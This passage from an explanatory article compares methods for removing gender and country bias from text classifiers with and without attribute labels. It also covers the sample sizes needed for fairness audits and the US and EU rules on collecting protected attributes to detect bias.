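Gender was the weakest case. On SuperUser, a site about computers, the gap fell only from 11.6 to 10.4 points, and the 95% interval for the uncorrected gap was wide, from 4.7 to 22.3, because the test had fewer than 400 answers. With 50 directions removed by each method, the method that used gender labels left a smaller gap on SuperUser, 4.8 points. But its accuracy also rose, by 4 points on SuperUser and 9 on Stack Overflow. Erasure would not normally cause such a rise, so I would not rely on that comparison.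 The gender labels came from matching display names to lists of British baby names.

### How the methods compare with label-based ones

The table gives the gap in percentage points. The fourth column gives the gap for the best method that used attribute labels in the same experiment, and the last column gives the accuracy lost by the method that did not use them.

| Study and data | No correction | Without labels | With labels | Accuracy lost |
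|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanov and colleagues, biographies | 17.3 | 16.5 | not tested | 0.7 |
| Orgad and Belinkov, biographies | 13.6 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| Orgad and Belinkov, tweets | 26.7 | 24.0 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
| Yin and colleagues, biographies | 13.5 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| Yin and colleagues, tweets | 24.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
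| *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, gender, SuperUser | 11.6 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 0.7 |

Of the methods that need labels for training, Yin and colleagues compared theirs only with linear erasure. They left out the label-based weighting that had worked best for Orgad and Belinkov, and scrubbing, which had cut the gap on the biographies to 12.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Their method might still have performed best, but nobody has run all of these methods in one experiment.

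Group data was also needed to calculate every figure in the table. Without such data, a company using one of these methods would not know whether its own result was closer to a fall of 9.5 points or a rise of 0.1. For this reason, Orgad and Belinkov warn that their method could create false confidence, and advise developers to collect a small validation set with demographic labels.

There is a limit to how small the sample can be, though. With 100 qualified people in each group and true positive rates of about 80%, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 11 points. With 1,000 in each group, it is about 3.5 points.

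### Recording an attribute without deciding by it

A company can record gender without using it in decisions. An employer can ask applicants for their gender on a separate, voluntary form, keep the answers where neither the recruiters nor the model can use them, and match them to the decisions afterwards. The model still satisfies fairness through unawareness, because gender is not among its inputs. Using the labels to train the model is a further step that can push it towards proxies, as in the simulated employer's preference for long hair.

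Voluntary forms produce incomplete data. Wang and colleagues point out that people applying for jobs dominated by the other gender may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination. If the women who answer are those least likely to face discrimination, the audit will understate the gap between men and women.

American lending law makes it difficult even to collect protected attributes separately. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. However, lenders must request ethnicity, race and sex for loans to buy or refinance the applicant's main home, so that regulators can monitor the lenders, and they may ask in order to self-test their compliance. Outside these exceptions, a lender that wants to check its model for racial bias usually has to impute race.

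European law restricts collection too, but makes an exception for finding bias. The General Data Protection Regulation limits the processing of special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not gender or age. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so the text in force may now cover companies that the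 2024 version did not.
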